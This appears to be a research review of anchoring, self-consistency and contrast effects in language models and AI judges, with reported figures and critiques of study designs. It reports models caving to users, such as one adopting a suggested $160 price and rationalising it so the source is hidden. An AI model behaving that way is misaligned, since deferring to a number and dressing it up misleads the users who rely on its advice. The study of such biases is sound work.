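In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) separated knowing the answer from being sure of it, and found that only being sure made a model harder to anchor.

They took 50 factual questions from a collection of human anchoring experiments and put a sentence about a slot machine before each. One question was how old Gandhi was when he died, with 64 as the low anchor and 79 as the high one. They computed how likely each of six small open models was to give each of nine fixed answers, rather than sampling replies. For Gandhi, these answers ranged from 64 to 79. They repeated the calculation with no anchor, the low anchor and the high anchor.

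They defined certainty as the probability of the model's favourite answer when there was no anchor. Accuracy was the distance between the model's average answer and the truth, again with no anchor. To measure the effect of an anchor they used the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ |P(y | no anchor) − P(y | anchor)|

summed over the nine answers y. This is the amount of probability that moves from some answers to others. If the chance of "78" falls from 60% to 45% and the chance of "79" rises by the same 15 points, the TVD is 0.15.

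A one-SD increase in certainty was associated with a drop of about 0.04 in TVD. Accuracy had no detectable effect once the analysis controlled for certainty (p = 0.48). Models that were confidently wrong resisted anchors about as well as models that were confidently right. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) notes that models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate.

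Simple arithmetic can account for at least part of this. Suppose that seeing a number triples the odds that a model gives it as the answer. A confident model that previously gave the number a probability of 1% would now give it about 3%, while an unsure model that gave it 15% would now give it about 35%. The odds triple in both cases, but the probability rises about ten times as much in the unsure model. This is true whether or not the model's favourite answer is correct. A low TVD therefore doesn't prove that the anchor influenced a confident model less. Comparing changes in log-odds would test that better.

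How useful certainty was as a warning sign depended on the model's training. The six models included base models, which have only learned to continue text; instruction-tuned models, which were trained further to follow requests; and distilled models, which learned from a larger model's outputs. One SD more certainty went with a TVD about 0.08 lower in the instruction-tuned models and about 0.07 lower in the distilled models. The two base models showed almost no relation when pooled, but each showed one when analysed separately, though it was weak in the Qwen model. The pooled result may therefore only mean that the two models' levels of certainty were not comparable.

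High anchors also changed the probabilities more than low ones, particularly at medium certainty. In the instruction-tuned models, the average answer moved towards a high anchor on 78% to 86% of questions, but towards a low anchor on only 50% to 64%. A rate of 50% is no better than chance, so low anchors changed these models' answers without reliably lowering them. The base models moved towards both kinds of anchor at least 92% of the time.

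Owusu and Feldman suggest that models are more sensitive to numbers that extend the range of answers upwards, but this describes the asymmetry without really explaining it. The choice of anchors may contribute, since they came from experiments on people and were not always equally far from the truth. For example, Gandhi died at 78, so the high anchor was off by one year and the low anchor by 14. A fairer comparison would use anchors equally far from each model's own estimate.

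Their results come from a model choosing among nine listed answers, which included the anchors. A model writing freely could give a number outside that list. The main findings still held when they extended the question set to 99.

### When is following the anchor a mistake?

A number in a question is often a hint about the answer. People who ask whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords usually picked 2,500 because they think it's a sensible figure to ask about. Someone who knows little about fjords would be right to take that into account.

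We can calculate how much. Let m be the estimate before the hint, s the SD that expresses how uncertain it is, a the number in the question and e the typical error expected in that number. If both uncertainties follow bell curves, the best revised estimate is

m + w(a − m), where w = s² / (s² + e²)

If a perfectly rational estimator gives weight w to a hint, its revised estimates after a high and a low anchor of equal reliability differ by w times the gap between the anchors. Its anchoring index is therefore w. If the initial estimate is 1,000 fjords with an SD of 500, and the hint is 2,500 with a typical error of 500, the weight is 0.5 and the revised estimate is 1,750. If the initial SD is 100 instead, the weight falls to about 0.04 and the revised estimate is only about 1,058, although the initial estimate could be badly wrong in both cases.

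So a high index is not in itself evidence of an error, and neither is greater resistance in confident models, which the formula predicts. But the formula rules out any response to a number known to be random. Such a number has an unlimited expected error, so its weight should be zero however unsure the model is. Owusu and Feldman's models gave a slot machine's number a small weight when estimating Gandhi's age.

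The comparison test in SynAnchors gives no source for its anchors, so some of the anchoring it records could be sensible use of a hint. The stronger models responded much less often to the slot machine than to the comparison. GPT-4o was affected on 13% of questions against 37%, and Qwen3 on 5% against 33%. This would be expected if the models could tell a random number from a possible hint, but the two tests use different questions and thresholds, so the gap is only suggestive. Earlier work has the same ambiguity. Huang and colleagues describe Lou and Sun's experiments, first released in 2024, as using facts and expert opinions as hints, and an expert's opinion is normally a good reason to change an estimate. In a negotiation like those of Takenami and colleagues, the seller's opening price is also evidence of what the seller might accept.

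Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, about real quantities and invented commodities. The model's anchoring index was exactly zero on the real quantities and near total on the invented ones. Telling the model it was in an anchoring study made no difference. Bose notes that rational use of the only available signal would explain the result equally well. The result also fits Owusu and Feldman's findings, because a model is presumably more certain about familiar facts than about invented commodities. Since Bose's comparison changes knowledge and certainty together, it can't show which of them prevents anchoring.

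A cleaner test keeps the number the same and changes only its stated source. Jhang told models in one condition that the number came from an unrelated random-number generator, and in another that it came from a reliable reference source. The experiment covered 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors, and six configurations of current models. AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and, according to Jhang, does so across several ways of placing the anchor in a prompt.

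When the numbers came from a random source, the small model Qwen3-8B had an average index of about 0.95, meaning its estimates moved almost as far as the numbers did. Treating the numbers as reasonable hints can't justify this. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.04, close to the zero Bose found for real quantities. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small average indices. Formal tests found no reliable effect of random numbers in Claude Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b, although Jhang cautions that this doesn't prove there was none.

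The condition with the reliable source is harder to interpret. Its numbers were also wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a model that could recall the true value was right to ignore them, while one that couldn't had good reason to follow them. A low index could therefore reflect accurate recall or too little weight on a reliable source, and a high index could reflect a failure to recall the value or reasonable reliance on the source.

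Jhang ran a related experiment that used verdicts instead of numbers. Models estimated the probability that one of two options was better for a person. When the prompt said that an option had been randomly chosen as the default, several models' estimates changed little. When an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended the option, the estimate rose by more than 5 percentage points in every configuration. Current models can evidently give more weight to a source that is relevant to the question.

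It is less clear how random numbers affect the strongest models on questions they can't already answer. In Jhang's pilot, GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of the questions, so Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for them. That ability may explain much of their resistance on these questions. A model has no established answer to recall when it forecasts next year's interest rates or values a private company, and users who mention a figure in such a question rarely explain where it came from.

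## Does a model anchor on its own earlier answer to the same question?

A model's first answer alone gives it no new facts, so seeing that answer should make no difference when the user repeats the question. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025; journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested whether seeing the first answer has an effect of its own. The models chose between two options, so the experiment shows when they keep or abandon an answer, not how far an estimate moves.

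### Hiding the first answer

Each question offered two latitudes for a city, for example 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers made the wrong option by raising or lowering the true latitude by 50%. Their main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, got about three quarters of the questions right. It answered by letter, as in "My answer is b".

A second message then asked the model for its final answer. In half of the conditions, the first answer stayed visible in the conversation. In the other half, the researchers replaced the letter with "xx" and told the model that they had done so. The second message also reported advice from another language model, whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. This advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was neutral, with "xx" in place of the adviser's answer. The researchers invented the adviser and wrote its advice to fit each condition.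 Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations, at a temperature of 1.

The researchers counted a change of mind whenever the model's final choice differed from its first, whether or not the model was shown its first choice. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible.

Some of those changes are sampling noise. The condition with a hidden answer and neutral advice measures this noise, because the model gets no new information and can't see its earlier choice. It may still pick a different letter by chance, or because the wording of the second message slightly alters the probabilities. With the answer hidden, Gemma switched in 85.0% of cases after opposing advice and almost never after supporting advice. The average across the three kinds of advice was 32.5%, so the neutral rate must have been about 12%. Resampling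 alone could produce that much switching, since a model that picks one option 93% of the time will give different answers in about 13% of pairs of independent attempts.

When Gemma was shown its first answer and the advice was neutral, it never changed its answer. All the changes counted in the 13.1% followed opposing advice, after which Gemma changed its answer in 39.2% of cases.

Gemma's confidence moved in the same direction. The researchers measured confidence using the probabilities Gemma assigned to "a" and "b", after dividing the raw scores by 3.3 so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible on a separate set of questions. With neutral advice, Gemma's final confidence in its first choice was on average within 0.001 of its initial confidence when that choice was hidden, and 0.21 higher when it was visible. People also become more convinced of an option after choosing it,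 which psychologists call choice-supportive bias.

### What makes the model keep its answer?

The simplest explanation, that the model only copies the letter it sees, does not fit an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which Gemma usually changed a wrong answer. They asked Gemma which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it could do almost perfectly, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its own correct answer.

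Another possibility is that text in the conversation outweighs knowledge the model has to recall from training. The researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so the first answer and the facts were both in the text. Gemma still switched less often when its first answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

The result changed when the second message attributed the first answer to a different language model of similar size. Gemma then switched in 31.3% of cases with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it visible, a difference that could be due to chance. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the model's tendency to stay consistent with its own answers, not from anchoring on any earlier response.

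If Gemma gives its earlier answer more weight because the answer is its own, that is a mistake, since a similar model's independent answer would be some evidence about the latitude and repeating its own answer adds none. But the attribution prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which gave Gemma another reason to discount that model's answer. An extra condition describing Gemma's own accuracy as unknown would have helped to separate the two explanations.

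### Why the same model gives way to opposing advice

The study also found an opposite error. Let p be the model's confidence in its first choice and r the accuracy of an adviser who picks the other option. Bayes' rule gives the new confidence as

p′ = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Then

p′ = 0.80 × 0.30 / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

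Confidence should fall by 17 points, and the model should keep its answer. With two options, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

When Gemma's answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. In the example, confidence would drop by about 43 points, to 0.37, and the model would switch. Supporting advice changed its confidence by 1.095 times the Bayesian amount. The next table compares the confidence Gemma needed to resist opposing advice more than half the time with the confidence needed to keep the answer under Bayes' rule.

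| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence needed under Bayes' rule | Confidence Gemma needed, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row shows the clearest mistake. Gemma usually gave up answers in which it was 70% confident, even though the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as 50%, which is no better than guessing on a two-option question.

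A visible answer counteracts this. After correcting for the confidence boost from seeing the answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice still moved Gemma twice as far as it should. In the example, the advice would subtract about 34 points and the visible answer would add about 21, leaving a confidence of 0.67. This illustration applies averages to a single case, but it shows how the same model can keep an answer in some situations and abandon it in others. When there is no new information, only the boost operates and the model keeps its choice. When the opposing advice is moderately reliable, the two errors roughly cancel, and the resulting 0.67 is close to the correct 0.63. When the adviser is more accurate, the overreaction to the advice outweighs the boost and the model switches.

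Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential. But they point out that a generally deferential model would also overreact to agreement, which Gemma barely did.

They repeated the experiment on other models, using harder latitude questions for the two from OpenAI:

| Model | Fall in switching rate when answer visible (points) | Switching after opposing advice, hidden → visible | Reaction to opposing advice relative to Bayes' rule, answer hidden |
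|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 85.0% → 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 73.8% → 39.2% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 87.9% → 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 | 81.8% → 36.2% | not measurable |

OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate the last figure for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. A fifth model, a small one from DeepSeek, changed its answer more often when advice agreed with that answer than when advice opposed it, so the researchers did not analyse the model further.

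Both tendencies are clearest in GPT-4o. With neutral advice, making its answer visible cut switching from 35.2% to 0.7%. With opposing advice, it barely reduced switching. The GPT-4o results also reveal a weakness in the baseline. When the researchers hid the model's answer and gave neutral advice, its confidence in its first choice fell by about 0.15 on average, although the advice contained no new information. With the answer visible, confidence rose by about 0.14. Roughly half of the gap between the two conditions therefore came from a loss of confidence when the answer was hidden. The "xx" that masked the answer may have suggested that something was wrong with it.

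### Does it matter whose answer it is?

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) come closest to repeating the attribution test on other models. They took multiple-choice exam questions with four options, put each option in turn in either the model's own message or the user's, and asked the model how likely that option was to be correct.

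Six open models rated their confidence in an answer as a percentage, and their ratings averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared in their own message than when the identical answer came from the user. The difference ranged from 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points in Qwen3 30B. These ratings are numerical judgements, but they concern whether an answer is correct rather than a quantity such as a price.

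The researchers supplied every option as an answer, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and the models had chosen none of them. The difference therefore can't come from models knowing more about the answers they choose. Sycophancy doesn't explain it either, since that would favour the user's answers. The experiment had no condition in which the answer was attributed to neither the model nor the user, so it can't show whether a model's own message raises confidence or the user's message lowers it.

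Moral questions have no correct answer to recall, so an earlier answer might have more influence. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 dilemmas to rate from 1 (strongly prefer the first option) to 7 (strongly prefer the second). They found each model's most likely rating for each dilemma, then presented the dilemma again with a different rating, which they described as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as having switched if this different rating became more probable than its original rating.

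GPT-4o accepted 91% of ratings attributed to itself, 44% of those attributed to the user and 17% of those attributed to another AI. The order was the same for DeepSeek-V3.2, at 80%, 61% and 49%. The small model Qwen-2.5 accepted every rating attributed to itself or to the user, and 61% of those attributed to another AI. Attribution had a much weaker effect on the five newer models. The gap between "self" and "other AI" was 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max, the largest in this group.

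Wang and Koch traced part of the effect to the word "your". The usual prompt began "Note that your previous answer was", so they removed "Note that" and "your" separately on 20 dilemmas. Across the four models they tested this way, removing "your" significantly reduced the effect and removing "Note that" did not. For GPT-4o, though, both seemed necessary. It adopted the stated answer in 80.6% of cases with the full phrase, 24.2% with "your" but not "Note that", and 10.8% with neither.

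In a follow-up, Wang and Koch took the cases in which a model had accepted the planted rating and added an argument for its original rating. Most models still favoured the planted rating in 26% to 47% of these cases, and Qwen-2.5 did so in 86%. They describe this as path dependence, in which the model defends a position because it has committed to it. The design doesn't quite show this, because each follow-up was a separate call that restated the planted rating. The result may mean only that the planted rating sometimes outweighed the counterargument. The planted rating was also never the model's real answer, and a model that accepts the prompt as true may treat it as a report of its own considered view.

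*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models and found that they may judge options in ways that support their own initial choices. In *Kernels of selfhood* (2025), GPT-4o wrote either a positive or a negative essay about Vladimir Putin, and its attitude towards him then moved in the direction of the essay. The shift was larger when the researchers gave GPT-4o an apparent choice of which essay to write. An essay contains arguments as well as a verdict, so the shift could come from the model responding to those arguments, but it is harder to explain the effect of apparent choice that way.

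### Does a model put more money into its own failed investment?

People often invest more in a failing project because they started it, a tendency researchers call escalation of commitment. In the classic experiment, participants chose one of a company's two divisions to receive research money, learned how their choice had turned out, and then divided a second sum between the two. They gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

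Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, repeated the experiment with o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. The model first gave $10 million to one of two divisions. It was then told that five years had passed and shown the results, and it split a further $20 million between the two divisions. In the comparison condition, a predecessor had made the first decision.

| Result of the first investment | Second allocation after o4-mini's own choice | Second allocation after a predecessor's choice |
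|---|---|---|
| Failure | $4.65 million | $5.18 million |
| Success | $14.41 million | $14.19 million |

The model gave slightly less to a failing division when it had chosen that division itself, which is the opposite of the human result. The performance figures affected the amount far more than who had made the choice. The prompt warned the model that its job depended on good judgement, which may have made it more cautious about its own failures.

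Barkett and colleagues did produce escalation in two other set-ups. In one, two copies of the model discussed the second investment over three rounds of messages. They escalated in 99.2% of cases when they were equals, but in 46.2% when one was in charge and the other only advised. In the other, the prompt cast the model as a vice-president who had championed a declining division for over two decades. The vice-president owned stock options tied to the division, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. The model gave the division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

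Neither result is good evidence of self-anchoring. The discussions changed both the number of models and their roles. The vice-president's history came entirely from the prompt, since the model had made no earlier decision, and the stock options gave the character a financial reason to favour the division. Only the first experiment compares the model's own choice with someone else's, but it asks for allocations of money, not estimates of an unknown quantity.

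### What happens when a user challenges a price?

Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) offer more direct evidence about numbers in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to recommend a launch price for a premium T-shirt that cost $12 to make. Without any suggestion, Claude's recommendations averaged $63.71 and GPT-5.4 Mini's averaged $56.97.

In one condition, the first message included a suggested price and its source, such as an intern, a manager or the consulting firm McKinsey. In another, the model first gave its own price, and the user then replied, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and made the same suggestion. The model ends up with the same information about the T-shirt in both cases, so a difference between the final prices is a form of path dependence.

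The table shows how far the average price moved from the model's unprompted average. Each figure is an average over seven sources, and the "after" columns show the shift after a single challenge. Apart from the two extremes, the suggested prices differ between the models because the researchers set them relative to each model's usual answer.

| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Claude, suggestion before its answer | Claude, suggestion after its answer | GPT, suggestion before its answer | GPT, suggestion after its answer |
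|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | −$0.9 | −$0.1 | −$5.3 | $0.0 |
| $30 / $26 | −$4.4 | −$29.4 | −$8.3 | −$0.2 |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.4 | −$11.7 | −$4.5 | −$2.2 |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.4 | +$14.0 | +$11.4 | +$3.8 |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.4 | +$26.9 | +$17.8 | +$1.8 |
| $160 / $160 | +$5.2 | +$15.8 | +$12.7 | +$0.7 |

A suggested price moves Claude much further if Claude has already given its own price, except when the suggestion is below cost. GPT-5.4 Mini instead moves much less after answering. When $90 is suggested, its average price is about $75 if the suggestion comes first and about $59 if it comes after the model's own answer.

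Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that a suggestion moves both models substantially more when it comes after the model's own answer than when it comes before. That fits Claude's average prices, but for GPT-5.4 Mini it holds only for how often the model adopts the suggestion exactly. When the suggestion was $70, GPT-5.4 Mini gave exactly that price 7% of the time if the suggestion came first and 32% of the time if it came after an answer. But when the suggestion came first, 85% of the model's prices were within $2 of it. When it came after an answer, the model mostly either accepted the suggestion or kept something like its own price. The two thirds of prices that were not $70 averaged about $56.50, close to the model's usual price.

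Claude's averages also combine two distinct groups of answers. After a challenge suggesting $100, it adopted exactly that price in 63.6% of conversations, and many of the remaining answers stayed near its original price. After up to five challenges, it had accepted $160 in 83.4% of conversations, but it never accepted $1,000. In one conversation, Claude recommended $48 and called it a competitive launch price for a premium basic. When the user replied that an intern had suggested $160, Claude raised its price to $160 and argued that the T-shirt belonged in the luxury tier. Someone who saw only the final reply could not tell that the number came from the intern.

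GPT-5.4 Mini's smaller price changes are consistent with self-anchoring, but they may have been limited by the justification in its first reply rather than by the number. Claude's larger changes are also hard to interpret, because the researchers never asked "Are you sure?" without also suggesting a price. The changes could come from the expression of doubt, the suggested price, or both. To measure self-anchoring on prices, researchers would need to ask for the price again without suggesting one, once with the first price visible and once with it masked.

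## Do scores given earlier in a conversation change later ones?

A model judge usually scores many essays, comments or code changes, and sending many of them in one conversation is cheaper than opening a new conversation for each. When the model scores a later item in that conversation, its input also contains the scores it gave earlier ones.

Temkit's AMEL study, named after the "accumulated message effect", tested this with yes/no judgements. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for production, forum comments were appropriate and meals were healthy, with 21 test items of each kind. Each model judged every item in a fresh conversation and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with the answers already filled in. These answers were 90% "no" in some histories, 90% "yes" in others and evenly split in the rest. Temkit repeated each combination ten times, making 84,088 calls in total.

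### Which way did the verdicts move?

Temkit gave each combination of item, model and history a bias score:

bias score = P(r | history) − P(r | no history)

The answer r is "yes" after a mostly "yes" history and "no" after a mostly "no" or balanced one, so a positive score means that a lopsided history moved the model towards its majority answer. The average score was −0.054, a shift of about five percentage points away from the majority answer. Dividing this average by the spread of the scores gives d = −0.17 (95% interval −0.21 to −0.13). Ten of the 12 models had a statistically significant shift. GPT-4.1 Nano had the largest (d = −0.34), while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were both at −0.17. The small model Qwen3 4B moved towards the majority answer, at +0.19.

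The direction of the effect is less clear than its existence. Temkit interprets the negative average as a pull towards "no" and says that models conform to the history. The formula implies the opposite:

| History | Average bias score | Implied change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.113 | up 11 points |
| Half and half | −0.101 | up 10 points |
| 90% "yes" | +0.053 | up 5 points |

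Other results in the study fit the formula better than the interpretation. Temkit read the token probabilities of GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B on the code questions. The probability of "yes" started at 0.13 and 0.14, respectively, and rose after both mostly "yes" and mostly "no" histories. In another example, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected an angry forum comment in all ten fresh conversations but approved it in all ten that followed a mostly "no" history, which Temkit records as a score of −1.

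If the formula is right, the headline five-point figure averages scores that refer to different answers, and "yes" rose by about nine points on average. Models also became more lenient after a run of rejections than after a run of approvals, which is a contrast effect. This may be because the verdicts in the histories were correct, so a mostly "no" history was also a run of bad code or nasty comments, and a borderline item may have looked good by comparison. Testing histories with wrong verdicts would help separate the influence of the earlier answers from that of the items, but Temkit did not do this.

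Most of the change came from having earlier judgements of any kind, since the balanced history moved models nearly as much as the mostly "no" one. The length of the history alone doesn't explain the change. On the code questions, 50 balanced judgements changed GPT-4.1 Nano's share of "no" answers by 30 points, but 50 trivia questions, such as what the capital of France is, changed it by only 5, which could be chance. For Llama 3.2 3B, the changes were 45 and 18 points.

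Scores moved further on items that models answered less consistently. Where a model's ten fresh answers often differed, d was −0.36, compared with −0.15 where all ten matched.

AMEL's main limitation here is that it has only yes/no answers, so it can't show how far a score out of ten or a probability would move. About 7% of the replies had no clear "yes" or "no", mostly because Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6 hedged. The value of d would be −0.03 if all of these replies had gone against the effect and −0.32 if all had gone with it, though neither extreme is likely. The most common answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations, but Temkit did not compare two sets of fresh answers to show how many such changes arise by chance.

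### What if the judge sees an earlier score for the same text?

Kapetanovic and colleagues studied numerical scores when the earlier score belongs to the text under review. Eight model judges scored 20 fixed texts in three conditions: with no earlier information, with a note that the text was a revision, and with that note plus an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a random prior score below 4. They made 100 calls for each combination of model, text, condition and temperature, and 185,271 of the 192,000 calls gave a usable score.

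The table compares the third condition with the first. A text counts as accepted if it scores at least 4.

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
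| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

The effect on decisions depends on how many scores are close to 4. Llama 3.2 3B lowered its scores more than three times as much as Gemma 2 9B, but its acceptance rate fell less. The last two changes in acceptance rate are small enough to be due to chance. Within the Llama family, the size of the score change did not follow model size, since the smallest model's scores changed most and the middle-sized model's changed least.

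These drops look like anchoring on a low number, but the attempt number could also have caused them, since "attempt 4" suggests that a text has already failed three times. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that they would need a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in the same place to isolate the effect of the score.

The prior scores were also all low, because the experiment imitates a system in which accepted texts never come back for review. The lower scores could therefore come from a judge that moves towards the prior score or from one that is stricter with resubmitted work. A prior score of 4.9 on a text that normally gets 4.2 would distinguish them, since only the first judge would raise its score. The scale's upper limit is a smaller worry. Texts that normally score close to 5 have little room to rise, but scores still dropped by an average of 0.23 for texts that normally scored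 between 3.0 and 4.5.

*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) tests the high scores missing from the evidence above, though on a different kind of judge. It covers three "typed decision models", which return a rating directly instead of writing a reply. The models rated 1,500 texts for each of three tasks: the humour of headlines, the helpfulness of answers and the relevance of summaries. The prompt included either the top or the bottom rating for the text, attributed to an earlier automated judge.

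In all nine combinations of model and task, ratings were higher after an earlier rating at the top of the scale than after one at the bottom. The gap ranged from 0.8% of the scale's length, for Clef Flash on summaries, to 19.1%, for Perplexity Decider on humour, or 0.04 to 0.96 points on a 0–5 scale. Both prompts had the same format, so the gap must come from the rating attributed to the earlier judge. Perplexity Decider gave identical scores whenever the researchers repeated a request unchanged, so a model can score consistently and still be easy to influence.

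### Did a warning or step-by-step reasoning help?

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two instructions as remedies on GPT-4.1, using a single summary at temperature zero. The first told the model to analyse each scoring criterion separately before giving a score. The second told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. The last column shows how much the score rose for each extra point on the prior score.

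| Instruction | Score without earlier information | Score with it | Change | Rise per point of prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Neither instruction reduced the drop in the summary's score. Step-by-step analysis made the drop larger, mainly by raising the score the summary received without any earlier information. It also made the model more sensitive to the prior score. With the warning, the value of the prior score no longer mattered, but the summary still lost almost half a point. Comparing only low prior scores with higher ones would have made the warning appear to work.

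The warning worked better on categories. The researchers took 219 messages that a compliance system had classified correctly and showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label as the earlier decision. Under the standard instruction, the wrong label reduced the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. Step-by-step analysis lowered accuracy in both conditions, to 68.0% without the wrong label and 62.6% with it.

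A second set of 222 messages, all originally misclassified, better shows the effect of the revision note alone. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them with no earlier information and 23.0% when told it was looking at a revision, so the note alone evidently did not lower the correction rate here. When the prompt also included the old wrong label and an attempt number, the model corrected only 11.3%.

### Does the effect build up or appear all at once?

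In both studies, much of the shift appeared as soon as the input contained any earlier judgement, and further judgements often added little. In AMEL, the average shift was the same after 5 turns as after 50. Temkit did not test fewer than five turns, so the effect could have levelled off after a single turn or built up over the first few.

Temkit also placed five mostly "no" turns at the start, at the end or throughout a conversation of 50 turns that was otherwise balanced. On the code questions, the bias scores for GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B averaged −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38. Temkit concludes that five biased turns are enough to bias the models wherever they appear. But a completely balanced history of 50 turns gave the same two models scores of −0.30 and −0.45 on the same code, an average of about −0.38, so the five biased turns may have had no effect.

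Kapetanovic and colleagues computed GPT-4.1's probabilities for the first digit of the score it would give, as a judge, to a piece of creative writing. Without a prior score, "5" had a probability of 0.93 and "4" had 0.07. With one, the probability of "4" rose to 1.00, and it made almost no difference whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. A judge that averaged its own opinion with the prior score should have scored the piece higher after 3.9 than after 1.0. The first digit is a coarse measure, though, because it would not show a change from 4.2 to 4.6.

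On the summary in the remedies test, GPT-4.1's score varied with the value of the earlier one: a prior score of 3.9 led to a score about 0.8 points higher than a prior score of 1.0 did. The evidence supports at most the conclusion that GPT-4.1 can react to both the presence and the value of an earlier score, in proportions that depend on the text. AMEL also has an exception, in which Llama 3.2 3B's probability of "yes" on the code questions continued to rise between 5 and 50 turns, by 0.04 after mostly "no" histories and 0.13 after mostly "yes" ones.

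Temkit calls the shift "continuous", referring to the probabilities behind the answers rather than to a gradual build-up. These probabilities moved on many items, including ones where the final answer stayed the same, so the changed verdicts were not just a few borderline cases flipping.

### When does a good item make the next one look worse?

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found a contrast effect between consecutive verdicts. They gave three model judges the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, and each judge accepted or rejected all 30 in turn in one shared context. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

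Part of this gap could arise without any influence between verdicts. Each proposal appears once per batch, so when the judge has just accepted a strong one, the next comes from a slightly weaker remaining pool. With 30 proposals, this can account for at most 1/29, or 3.4 points. Li and Ding's statistical model removes the problem by giving each proposal its own quality, θ:

log-odds of acceptance = θ + β × (1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal, otherwise 0) + γ × (1 if the proposal is first in the batch, otherwise 0) + u

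Here, u represents how strict or lenient the judge is across a whole batch. The estimate of β was negative for all three judges, so an earlier acceptance made another less likely. Only the immediately preceding verdict affected Gemini's next one, while each of the last three affected Claude Haiku 4.5's.

The batch term u was also large. For GPT-5.4-mini its standard deviation was about 1.1 in log-odds, so a 50% chance of acceptance in an average batch would be about 75% in a batch one standard deviation more lenient. Verdicts in the same batch can therefore be similar even though each one makes the opposite verdict more likely next. Li and Ding do not explain why some batches are more lenient.

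Graded scores can show contrast too. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) had models rate how relevant documents were to a search topic, and varied which documents came first in the batch. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B gave later documents lower scores when the earlier ones were highly relevant. Researchers call this threshold priming, because good early documents seem to raise the standard for the rest. These models are old, but newer ones could be tested with the design used in a follow-up, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025). Each batch starts with four or eight documents rated 0 or 3 for relevance, followed by documents of intermediate relevance, rated 1 or 2, whose scores are measured.

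### Can earlier ratings help a model use a scale?

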